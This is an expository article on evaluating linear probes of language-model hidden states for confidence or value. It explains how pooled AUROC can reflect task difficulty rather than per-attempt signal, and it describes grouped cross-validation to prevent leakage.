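# Probing language models for confidence or value without reading off the task: grouped cross-validation, detrending and within-task tests

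## What a confidence or value probe is, and how it can succeed by recognising the task

A linear probe is a small statistical model, usually a logistic or ridge regression, that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. Researchers fit probes to large language models partly to find out whether a model's internal state predicts how an attempt at a problem will turn out. A confidence probe estimates the probability that the model's answer is, or will be, correct. A value probe estimates the reward that a partly written solution will eventually receive. A developer could use these estimates to stop reasoning once the answer is probably right, or to abandon an agent's run that will probably fail.

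Both kinds of probe often score well, but the scores are hard to interpret. Some problems are much harder than others, and a model's internal state differs from one problem to the next. A probe can therefore rank successes above failures across a mixed set of problems just by recognising the problem, even if it carries no information about whether a given attempt is going well.

### Hidden states and linear probes

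A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, called the hidden state or activation, which depends only on that token and the text before it. One model studied in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) has 40 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens yields 400,000 vectors. In practice, researchers pick a few layers and a position, often the last token of the prompt or the last token written so far.

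For a yes/no label y, the probe takes a hidden state h and returns

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts only the weights w, one per coordinate, and the offset b; the language model stays frozen. The fit minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights:

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖².

The probe in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has this form, with each coordinate of h standardised first. For a numerical label, ridge regression minimises

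Σ (y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

and if the data are centred the solution is w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy, where H holds one hidden state per row. The penalty λ matters because hidden states often have more coordinates than there are examples. An unpenalised linear probe can then usually fit any labels exactly, random ones included, so a score means something only on data outside the training set.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the method and compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. They found that probe error fell in deeper layers of image classifiers, even though later layers cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones. A linear probe therefore measures how easily a linear classifier can extract information, rather than whether the information is present. A probe can also score well on a network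 that has learned nothing. When Alain and Bengio probed a digit classifier before training, its random features alone lowered the test error from 8% to 2%.

### AUROC as a probability over pairs

Most of the results below come as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. An equivalent definition is easier to work with. Take every pair made of one successful and one failed attempt, and count the share in which the success has the higher score, with ties counting half:

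AUROC = Pr(score of success > score of failure) + ½ Pr(the scores tie).

AUROC is the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the success scores higher, with ties counted as half. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.2, the success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A constant score gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not measure calibration, since squaring every score in the example would leave it unchanged. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) starts from this definition because pairs from the same task and pairs from different tasks test different things.

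### Confidence and value

A task here is one problem with a fixed prompt, an attempt is one sampled solution or agent run, and a prefix is the part of the attempt written so far. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, borrow the definition of value from reinforcement learning:

V(s_t) = E[r(s_T) | s_t].

Let s_t be the prompt plus the first t steps, s_T the finished response and r the final reward. With a pass/fail reward, V(s_t) is the probability that the model reaches a correct answer when it continues from s_t. Confidence before the answer is complete has the same target, so whether a paper calls it confidence or value mostly depends on the tradition the paper comes from. Value depends on the model and its sampling settings.

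Before the model has written anything, V(s_0) is simply its success rate on the task. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, use exactly this quantity, read from the initial hidden state, as their estimate of question difficulty. The value of any later prefix therefore splits into two parts:

V(s_t) = V(s_0) + [V(s_t) − V(s_0)].

The first term is the same for every attempt at a task, so only the bracket varies between attempts. The bracket averages to zero over all the attempts the model might make at the task. Its spread is zero at the start and never shrinks as the attempts proceed, until each has succeeded or failed. Early in an attempt, most of the variation in value may therefore come from differences in task difficulty, and a probe that returned V(s_0) at every prefix could have a small error without tracking how the attempt is going.

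### Three kinds of label

Nobody observes V directly, so a probe needs a stand-in to train on.

The easiest label to obtain is the final outcome, copied to every prefix of the attempt. Squared error and cross-entropy both push a prediction towards the average outcome given the hidden state, so 0/1 labels can in principle teach a probe the probability of success. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) adds the condition that the state the probe reads must retain whatever in the prefix predicts the outcome. But all prefixes of an attempt share one label, so they are not independent observations. Labels differ between attempts at the same task only if the task is mixed, with at least one recorded success and one recorded failure. If two tasks have success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 and equally many attempts, the outcome has a total variance of 0.25, of which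 0.16 lies between the tasks and 0.09 within them. In a collection of agent runs from 17 models in ten domains, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues attributed about 70% of the variance to differences between model–task pairs, and across their five sets of runs only 22% to 41% of the pairs were mixed.

Xu and colleagues avoid regressing directly on the final reward because such a probe can rely on fixed features of the question. Their probe is a two-layer network, so it is not linear. They train it by temporal-difference learning, which penalises the gap between its predictions at successive steps and ties only the last prediction to the reward. However, their main test applies the probe to the hidden state at s_0, which depends only on the prompt, so the AUROC can only measure how well the probe ranks questions.

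Researchers who explicitly want to predict difficulty use a task's success rate as the label. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) sampled 30 answers to each question and trained an extra output of the model to predict the probability that the model answers correctly. This label varies between tasks but is constant within one. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), the label also varies slightly within a task, because each attempt is labelled with the success rate of the *other* attempts to keep its own reward from leaking into its label. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success is labelled 3/7 and each failure 4/7, so successes get slightly lower labels than failures on the same task.

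Only continuation sampling tracks the attempt itself. The researcher keeps a prefix of the attempt, has the model finish it K times, and uses the share of correct endings as the label. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the success probability as a hidden quantity that these samples estimate with error, and the error is large when K is small. Bulut uses four continuations and looks for prefixes where at least three succeed. If the true rate is 0.5, this happens with probability (4 + 1)/16 = 0.31. Requiring at least six successes out of eight lowers the probability to 37/256 = 0.14. Bulut gave eight attempts to each of 148 cases whose first four had split. Of these cases, 55 ended with two successes or fewer, 38 with six or more, and the other 55 with three to five.

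This noise harms comparisons within a task more than comparisons between tasks, because averaging over a task's many prefixes cancels much of it. Suppose the true values of prefixes at one task centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. With K = 4, only 28% of the label's variance within that task comes from differences in true value. With K = 16 the share rises to 61%, but labelling takes four times as many continuations. *ExTra* (2026) used 9,600 continuations to label 600 prefixes. It reports correlations within each problem as its main statistic because problem difficulty confounds the pooled correlation.

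| Label | Between tasks | Between attempts at one task | Along one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome copied to every prefix | varies | varies on mixed tasks only | constant |
| Success rate of the task | varies | constant, or slightly reversed if leave-one-out | constant |
| Success rate of sampled continuations | varies | varies | varies, with sampling noise |

All three labels vary between tasks, so knowing the task helps to predict any of them.

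### The shortcuts, and the evidence that probes can take them

A probe can exploit task identity, task difficulty, and the position or length of the text. These are a problem only if a linear probe can read them from the hidden states, and there is good evidence that it can.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied two open models' attempts at 500 software-repair tasks, with ten attempts per task. They replayed the stored tokens and read the hidden state at the end of the first, third, fifth and tenth turns. The activations predicted trajectory length with an R² (the share of variance predicted) of up to 0.98, and identified the code repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00. Many tasks can share a repository, so this does not quite prove that a probe can identify the task. But if success rates differ between repositories, recognising the repository is enough to give a probe some predictive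 power.

Linear probes can predict a task's difficulty before the model begins its answer. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted linear probes to 60 models at the last tokens of the prompt. The best probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty ratings for competition mathematics and 0.81 for competitive programming, both derived from human performance. For school arithmetic, with difficulty derived from other language models' success rates, the best correlation was 0.58. The confound in a confidence probe is how hard the task is *for the model being probed*, which neither kind of rating measures exactly. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a closer measure, whether the model's own first attempt passed. Across 444 programming tasks, a linear probe at the last prompt token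 predicted this with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.657 for prompt length alone. With one attempt per task, no task could appear in both the training and the test data. But the probe reads a vector computed before the attempt begins, which would be the same for every attempt from that prompt, so the 0.881 must reflect something about the model and the task rather than the particular attempt.

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remained in a response. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school arithmetic, the average error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 70.2 for always guessing the median. Probes trained on shuffled targets did little better than that guess. Probes could partly predict the total length even at the end of the prompt, with an error of 42.3 tokens compared with 58.7 for the median guess. A regression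 on prompt length and word frequencies achieved about half of that improvement.

A probe can use length as a shortcut when length correlates with the outcome. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding-agent runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. If every prefix is labelled with its run's outcome, late positions come disproportionately from failures, and a probe that reads only the position beats chance. Length can also distort continuation labels. Bulut allowed each continuation 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and in one model the value seemed to jump partway through some solutions. With 4,096 tokens allowed, the model solved the same problems from prefixes of 16 tokens, so the apparent jumps marked the point where the remaining work began to fit the budget.

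Correct and incorrect answers to the same question can still differ in timing, so holding the question fixed does not remove that cue either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run their layers repeatedly. In 78% of its 237 same-question pairs, the conclusion appeared later in the correct answer than in the incorrect one. A classifier using word frequencies from the same 48 tokens separated the pairs as well as the hidden-state probe did.

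### From control tasks to correctness probes

Before confidence probes, researchers already worried that probes for grammar might succeed by recognising their input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that labels parts of speech had found grammatical structure or had merely memorised which word takes which tag. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer scored almost the same on the real task, 97.3%, but it scored 92.8% on the control, which reduced its selectivity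 to 4.5 points.

Linear probes do better in this comparison, but they still memorise a great deal, scoring 71.2% on random tags. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that random-tag controls suit properties of single words but are less clear for whole sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes their premise, since the representation may still contain the information needed to reproduce random tags. Control labels matched by position adapt the idea to long texts.

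Researchers also began to train probes to predict truth and correctness. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network in 2023 to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, and later work did the same with linear classifiers. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) uses probes to predict whether the intermediate answers in a chain of reasoning are correct, and to stop generation early. When the target is an outcome, the task plays the role that the word played in earlier probes, because it is an input that recurs, has a typical label and is easy to recognise.

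### Decodable, correctly named, and used

A high score on properly held-out data shows that the label can be decoded from the hidden states. It does not show whether the decoded information is confidence in this attempt or the difficulty of its task. Telling them apart requires a different choice of data and pairs, so that difficulty cannot help the probe.

Neither answer shows that the model uses the information. Belinkov stresses that the probe and the model are fitted separately, so a probe's success shows only that the representation correlates with the label. He cites an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the task the model had been trained on. Conversely, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* cites work by Nadaf in which adding vectors to the activations steered a model's output in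 5 of 72 cases where three different decoding methods had failed to find the answer.

Showing that a model uses the information a probe reads requires intervening on the model. Xu and colleagues set to zero the 1% of coordinates that mattered most to their value probe, one layer at a time, and accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates left it at 74.6%. They call this result preliminary, partly because the chosen coordinates may overlap with those of unusually large magnitude, and removing such coordinates could damage reasoning whatever they encode. Even conclusive evidence of use would not show that the probe reads value rather than difficulty, because a model might well use a representation of difficulty too.

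## What a pooled AUROC measures when tasks differ in difficulty

Researchers usually pool attempts at many tasks and compute one AUROC over all pairs of a successful and a failed attempt. Some pairs join two attempts at the same task, and these test whether a probe can distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. The rest join attempts at different tasks, where the success may score higher only because its task is easier. The larger the share of same-task pairs, the more the pooled AUROC reflects the probe's ability to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

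### Splitting the pairs

Suppose for now that one model made all the attempts. If task u has P_u successes and N_u failures, it supplies P_uN_u same-task pairs, and the whole set contains ΣP_u · ΣN_u pairs. The share that comes from the same task, the same-task pair weight, is

w = ΣP_uN_u / (ΣP_u · ΣN_u).

AUROC is an average over these pairs, so it equals the weighted average of its values on same-task and different-task pairs:

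A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross.

A_within is the within-task AUROC. It weights each task's own AUROC, A_u, by the number of pairs the task supplies:

A_within = ΣP_uN_uA_u / ΣP_uN_u.

A task that the model always solves or always fails has no pairs of one success and one failure, so it is excluded from the within-task AUROC. Bulut uses this decomposition, as do Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues.

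An attempt-blind predictor gives each attempt a score f(u) that depends only on the task u. Both attempts in a same-task pair therefore get the same score, and the tie counts as ½. This makes A_u equal to ½ for every mixed task, so A_within is exactly 0.5 for any f. If such a predictor has a pooled AUROC above 0.5, all of the excess comes from pairs of attempts at different tasks.

When each task has only one attempt, every task has either P_u = 0 or N_u = 0. Then w = 0, A_within is undefined, and the pooled AUROC equals A_cross.

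With several attempts per task, w is still small. Let each of T tasks have n attempts, with observed success rate p_u on task u and average success rate p̄. The factors of n² cancel, which leaves

w = (1/T) · [average of p_u(1 − p_u)] / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

The ratio on the right is the share of the outcome's variance that lies within tasks. It cannot exceed 1, so w cannot exceed 1/T. Adding tasks drives w towards zero, and collecting more than a few attempts per task hardly raises it. A small w is therefore not by itself a sign of confounding. If all tasks were equally hard, difficulty could not help a probe, yet w would still be only 1/T, which is tiny in a large benchmark. Confounding becomes a concern when w is small and success rates also vary across tasks.

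### Two Django tasks, then five hundred

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the decomposition with two software-repair tasks from Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. Their predictor uses no information about the individual run. It gives every run its task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for django-10914 and 0.9 for django-10973. Because it predicts failure, a failed run should score higher than a successful one, but the rest of the arithmetic is the same.

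There are ten successes and ten failures, hence 100 pairs:

| | 1 failure on the easy task (score 0.1) | 9 failures on the hard task (score 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 successes on the easy task (score 0.1) | 9 ties | 81 correct |
| 1 success on the hard task (score 0.9) | 1 error | 9 ties |

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 18/2)/100 = 0.90. The 18 ties are the same-task pairs, so w = 0.18 and A_within = 0.5. The predictor orders 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, so A_cross = 0.988. The weighted average, 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988, is again 0.90. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, use an example with the same counts and also get 0.9 pooled and 0.5 within each question.

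With 500 such tasks, half of each kind, there are 2,500 successes and 2,500 failures, which form 6.25 million success-failure pairs. Only 500 × 9 = 4,500 of these pairs compare attempts at the same task, so the weight w falls to 0.00072. The pooled AUROC is still 0.90, but nearly all the ties are now between attempts at different tasks with the same failure rate.

The share of pairs that come from the same task, w, is also small in real collections. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured w = 0.00068 for the coding model Laguna-XS.2, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. At that value, raising the within-task AUROC from 0 to 1 would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.001 if the ordering of different-task pairs stayed the same. In their 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a system that lets a language model edit and test code, 220,055 of roughly 890 million pairs matched on both task and model,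 giving w = 0.00025.

Information about the attempt can still raise a pooled AUROC, because it also helps rank attempts at different tasks. In the 500-task example, a predictor that also ordered successes and failures correctly among tasks of equal difficulty would reach 0.99. But an AUROC of 0.90 could come from perfect knowledge of difficulty alone, or from rougher knowledge of difficulty combined with some information about the attempt.

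Scores that vary between attempts can also reflect the task more than the attempt. Zhou and colleagues study token-level certainty, which is how concentrated a model's next-token probabilities are. They tested four measures of it on five models and averaged the results over three benchmarks. For every combination of measure and model, certainty ranked questions by the model's success rate better than it separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance on answers to the same question but were better at indicating which questions the model tended to get right.

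### How high difficulty alone can score

The best possible attempt-blind predictor ranks tasks by their true success rates. How well it does depends on how much those rates vary. If every task had the same rate, it would score 0.5. If the rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a randomly chosen success would come from a task with rate p with density 2p, and a randomly chosen failure with density 2(1 − p). The chance that the success comes from the easier task is then

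∫₀¹ 2x(2x − x²) dx = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

Nobody knows a model's true success or failure rate on a real task, so Bulut and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate it for each attempt as the rate across the model's *other* attempts at the same task.

| Attempts scored | Pooled AUROC without reading the attempt |
|---|---|
| 80,036 SWE-agent coding runs by three Llama-3 models | 0.945 |
| 67,074 coding runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.974 |
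| 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 maths problems | 0.873 |
| 16,384 Llama-3.3-70B answers to 64 questions from GPQA-diamond | 0.917 |
| 1,024 solutions to 128 maths problems by a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model | 0.981 |

The predictor reached an AUROC of 0.873 on the DeepSeek-R1 data, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. For those problems, the score was whether that attempt had passed. Bulut thinks 0.873 is probably an underestimate because the dataset's curators had narrowed its range of difficulty. For the 7-billion-parameter model, which had 255 other attempts per problem, the AUROC was 0.981. GPQA-diamond consists of difficult science questions with four options, so random guesses are right a quarter of the time. Guessing makes hard questions look less hard and should lower the AUROC, but it was still 0.917.

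These figures are ceilings because the predictor uses the model's record on each task, which a probe would not have for a new task. Without that record, the scores are much lower. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor on the issue text and repository name, keeping test tasks out of training, and its pooled AUROC was 0.598 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.616 on the Qwen3-Coder runs. A probe may do better than this text-based predictor because hidden states carry information about difficulty, but the ceiling doesn't show how much of that information a given probe recovers.

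### The leave-one-out artefact

Leaving out the attempt being scored prevents its outcome from predicting itself. It also reverses the order within tasks, as it does for leave-one-out training labels. If k of n attempts at a task succeed, the scores are

(k − 1)/(n − 1) for a success and k/(n − 1) for a failure.

The leave-one-out success rate scores each attempt by the success rate of the other attempts at the same task, so in any task with both outcomes, failures score higher than successes. On the easy Django task, each success would score 8/9 and the one failure would score 1. The within-task AUROC of this score is therefore exactly 0 on every mixed task. The right reference for a probe's within-task AUROC is 0.5, the value for a score that is constant within the task, because even a probe with no information about the attempt would appear to do much better than 0. Esfandyaridoulabi and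 colleagues accordingly use the leave-one-out rate for the pooled 0.945 and the ordinary task average for the within-task 0.500, so these two numbers belong to slightly different scores.

The reversal also distorts the within-task AUROC of predictors that use the task's record as one of several inputs. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues combined the leave-one-out failure rate with features of the current run, they could report a pooled AUROC but no meaningful within-task AUROC.

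Keeping the attempt in the average causes the opposite problem. With one attempt per task, the "success rate" is the outcome itself, so the AUROC is 1. The leak shrinks with more attempts but remains large. Suppose every attempt at every task has a 50% chance of success, so the tasks don't differ in difficulty. In a large set of tasks, scoring each attempt by its task's observed success rate, including its own outcome, still gives an expected AUROC of about 0.77 with four attempts per task and 0.68 with ten.

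Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used data from tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with about four runs per model–task pair. They split the runs into groups by domain, model and agent configuration, and kept 18 groups with enough mixed outcomes. The median ceiling, meaning the pooled AUROC from scoring each run by its task's success rate, was 0.954 when that rate included the run's own outcome and 0.855 when it didn't. The first number is too high because outcomes leak into the scores, and the second is probably too low because three other runs give a noisy estimate of the success rate. A predictor using the true rates would probably score between the two. Even by the lower estimate, difficulty alone can produce a respectable pooled AUROC.

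### Setting the ceilings beside published probes

Bulut gives the published range for probes of reasoning models as 0.79 to 0.95. The range covers different models, datasets and points in the solution, but both ends match results in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), which fitted a linear probe to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solving maths problems. The probe reached 0.79 on the hidden state after the first step of a solution and 0.95 on the state at the end. The ceilings of 0.873, 0.917 and 0.945 all fall inside the range.

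This comparison shows that, in general, a pooled AUROC in this range is not by itself evidence that a probe detects how an attempt is going. A probe's score of 0.85 supports the claim that the model represents early on whether it will succeed only if predictions based on task difficulty alone could not reach 0.85 on the same data. The ceilings show that such predictions often could.

The comparison doesn't show that any particular probe reads only difficulty. The ceilings come from different tasks and models, and a ceiling of 0.945 on coding runs is weak evidence of the ceiling on a maths benchmark, where success rates may be more or less spread out. Two predictors can also reach the same AUROC using different information. Bulut states that the comparison doesn't overturn any specific published number.

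Yuan and colleagues' paper illustrates why the distinction matters, because it includes a within-problem check. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared the probe's error scores for correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. For four models, between 13 and 24 problems had both correct and incorrect solutions, and the incorrect ones had higher error scores on average in all four models. The differences in means ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations, which would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69 if the scores were normally distributed with equal spread. So the probe probably carries some information about the attempt, though much less than an AUROC of 0.95 would imply. For a fifth model, trained for long reasoning, only 14 problems had both kinds of solution, and the difference was in the opposite direction but not statistically significant.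 The paper reports this check only for finished solutions, not for the 0.79 after the first step.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports an even earlier signal. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted 750 easier and 750 harder maths problems once each, and a probe fitted to its hidden states after only four tokens of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.84. David concludes that models internally track their own progress. But with one attempt per problem, w = 0, so his data cannot be used to test whether the probe separates better from worse attempts at the same problem. The model solved 85.1% of the easier problems and 32.1% of the harder ones, so a predictor based only on which half a problem came from would score 0.77. David's probe scored 0.77 within the easier half and 0.72 within the harder half. The split between halves therefore cannot fully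 explain the probe's performance, but problems within each half still differ in difficulty.

Probes of intermediate answers differ because one solution can contain several such answers, some correct and some not. Some of the pairs that AUROC compares can therefore come from the same problem, and even the same attempt. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* reports an AUROC above 0.9 for its best model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Bulut predicts that comparing against a question-only baseline and evaluating within problems would substantially shrink such results, but the ceilings do not test this prediction.

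A pooled AUROC could show, without further controls, that a probe uses information about the attempt beyond the task if it exceeded the AUROC of the best attempt-blind ranking of the same attempts by more than chance allows. This can't be checked directly with one attempt per task, because each task's observed success rate is then just the attempt's outcome, and ranking by those rates gives an AUROC of 1. Such data need baselines that predict difficulty from the task alone. With repeated attempts, researchers can estimate within-task AUROC directly.

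### When several models make the attempts

So far, one model has made every attempt. If the data come from several models, the two attempts in a pair can differ in model as well as task. Suppose the Django numbers described one task attempted by two models, with nine successes for the stronger and one for the weaker. A predictor that recognised only the model would have an AUROC of 0.90, even though every pair came from the same task. Within-task AUROC must therefore compare only attempts by the same model at the same task, so with several models, u in the formulas stands for a model–task pair.

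Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured how much task differences and model differences each contribute in their 17-model collection. A predictor given only the task's domain and a difficulty tier, which the benchmark's creators had assigned without seeing these outcomes, had a pooled AUROC of 0.826. A predictor given only the identity of the acting model had an AUROC of 0.568, and one given all three had 0.845. In this collection, differences between tasks therefore account for far more of the attempt-blind score than differences between models. The tiers were very informative, with failure rates of 0.313, 0.710 and 0.962 from the easiest to the hardest. A collection with similar tasks but very unequal models could easily show the reverse.

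Mixing models can even reverse a relationship. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that an agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones, but the pattern often reversed when they compared different agents on the same task. A probe that reads length could look useful or harmful depending on which pairs its evaluation contains.

### The same problem in medical testing

Medical statisticians had worked out this problem well before anyone probed a language model. Janes and Pepe (2009), in *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy*, proposed the covariate-adjusted ROC curve for diagnostic tests whose results depend on a patient characteristic, or covariate. In the working-paper version, *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (2006), they use the example of PSA, a blood protein that doctors measure to screen for prostate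 cancer. Men with prostate cancer tend to be older than men without it, and older men tend to have more PSA even without cancer. Some of the accuracy that a pooled ROC curve shows for PSA therefore comes from age, just as some of a probe's pooled AUROC comes from differences between tasks.

An ordinary ROC curve plots the share of cases a test detects against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, as one common threshold moves. Janes and Pepe instead give each covariate value z its own threshold, chosen so that the test wrongly flags the same share t of healthy people at every z. The adjusted curve then averages the covariate-specific curves over the cases:

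AROC(t) = E[ROC_Z(t)], with Z drawn from the cases.

The area under the covariate-adjusted ROC curve is the probability that a random case scores higher than a random healthy person *with the same covariate value*. If the cases are failed runs and the covariate is the model–task pair, this area is a within-task AUROC.

Pooling can also make a test look worse than it is. Janes and Pepe show that this happens when the covariate shifts everyone's scores but is unrelated to the disease and to how well the test separates cases from healthy people. Suppose a probe orders attempts perfectly within each of 500 tasks, each task has n successes and n failures, and the score ranges of different tasks don't overlap. Half of the success-failure pairs from different tasks are in the wrong order. Same-task pairs make up only w = 1/500 of all success-failure pairs, so the pooled AUROC is 0.002 × 1 + 0.998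 × 0.5 = 0.501.

Balancing the successes and failures within each task is thus not enough. Likewise, Janes and Pepe point out that matching healthy people to cases by age in a medical study does not adjust for age, and that the unadjusted curve is biased downwards. *ROCnReg* (2020), which describes software for such analyses, adds that the pooled curve can differ from the covariate-specific one even if the test is equally accurate at every covariate value. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) notes that the pooled and adjusted curves can also cross, in which case pooling makes the test look better at some thresholds and worse at others.

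Pooling can therefore rank two predictors in the wrong order. On the original Django runs, a monitor could rank each task's failures above its successes but give every run of the easy task a higher failure score than any run of the hard one. It would order all 18 same-task pairs correctly but only one of the other 82, for a pooled AUROC of 0.19. The predictor that uses no information from the run itself has 0.90. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of such reversals between sections of a benchmark and links them to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. It therefore does not use the pooled AUROC over the benchmark's four sections as a headline result.

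Janes and Pepe's covariate-adjusted area weights each covariate value by its number of cases, while the decomposition's A_within weights each task by its number of pairs. If a monitor scored 0.9 within the easy Django task and 0.5 within the hard one, the pair-weighted average would be 0.70, because each task supplies nine pairs. Weighting by failures, the cases here, would give the hard task nine times the weight of the easy one, and the average would fall to 0.54.

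## Splitting by task and fitting every preprocessing step inside the fold

The ceilings in the previous section depend on a model's record at each task, and a common way of splitting the data lets a probe learn that record for its test tasks. If a researcher holds out a random fifth of all attempts, nearly every test attempt has other attempts at the same task in the training set. Researchers can prevent this by holding out whole tasks and using only the training tasks to make every choice that depends on the data, from how to scale the hidden states to which layer to probe.

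### How a random split leaks

Attempts at the same task share a prompt and a topic, so their hidden states are more similar to each other than to those from other tasks. During training, the probe learns to give such states a score close to the average label of the task's training attempts. It then gives a test attempt at that task a similar score, whether or not the attempt is going well. With ten attempts per task assigned at random to five folds, the chance that a test attempt has no other attempt at its task in the training set is about one in two million.

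*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) points out that answer formats and cues to difficulty carry over in this way even when the text of the attempts differs. This overlap does not show up in the sizes of the training and test sets. In the data of *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), splitting by answer and splitting by question produce sets of almost the same size, but splitting by answer can put 92.6% to 95.7% of the questions classed as known in both sets.

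A linear probe has enough capacity to act as a lookup table from tasks to scores. If the tasks' mean activations are linearly independent, which requires at least as many coordinates as tasks, some weight vector gives each task any chosen score. With 500 tasks, 2,048 coordinates are more than enough. The penalty λ discourages such a solution but does not rule it out.

Suppose a probe works as a lookup table that uses only the task's identity and returns the average outcome of that task's training attempts. Take the two Django tasks, one with nine successes in ten attempts and the other with one in ten, and split them into five folds with two attempts at each task per fold. On the easy task, the fold with the single failure also contains one success. The eight training attempts all succeeded, so both test attempts score 1. In each of the other four folds, both test attempts succeeded, but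 only seven of the eight training attempts did, so both score 0.875. The failure therefore scores higher than eight of the nine successes and ties with the ninth, which gives a within-task AUROC of 0.056. The hard task gives the same value by symmetry. The pooled AUROC is 0.82, although the probe has no information that would help predict outcomes on a third task.

So this leak raises the pooled AUROC and lowers the within-task AUROC, for the same reason that the leave-one-out success rate ranks attempts backwards. Jan Kirin, who wrote *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found both effects in his own earlier results and describes them in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026). His data were pairs of replies to the same conversation, one preferred and one rejected. One probe scored single replies, and he split the data without keeping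 pairs together, so 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. Since partners always had opposite labels, a probe that gave each of these replies its partner's label and guessed on the rest would be right 13% of the time. Kirin's probe was right 21.75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and its accuracy rose above chance once he split by pair.

His other probe read the difference Δ between the two replies' activations and had the opposite problem. The data contained each pair twice, as +Δ and as −Δ with the reverse label, and a random split could put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe had no offset, so the score of −Δ was minus the score of +Δ, and classifying the training copy correctly guaranteed the right answer on the test copy. The probe scored 84.5% with a random split and between 56.5% and 61.5% when he split by pair,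 depending on how he truncated the text and which of the model's loops he read.

When the rows are prefixes of attempts rather than whole attempts, a random split also puts prefixes of the same attempt in both the training and test sets. If each prefix is labelled with the attempt's final outcome, a probe can predict the label by identifying the attempt, which raises the within-task AUROC too. Splitting by attempt prevents this leak but still leaves attempts at the same task in both sets. Splitting by task prevents both leaks, because all prefixes of an attempt belong to one task.

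### Grouped folds inside grouped folds

Grouped cross-validation keeps all rows of a group in one fold. Nesting a second round of it inside the training data lets the researcher choose settings without consulting the test tasks. The full procedure is:

1. Give every row a group label, normally its task, and assign whole groups to K outer folds. Do this once, and reuse the folds for every layer, baseline and control.
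2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. Divide the groups that remain into inner folds. For each combination of layer, token position, number of PCA components and penalty λ, fit the whole pipeline on all inner folds but one, score the one left out, and rotate until every inner fold has had its turn.
4. Keep the combination with the best inner score, and refit the pipeline with it on all rows outside the outer fold.
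5. Apply the fitted pipeline, unchanged, to the outer fold and store the scores.
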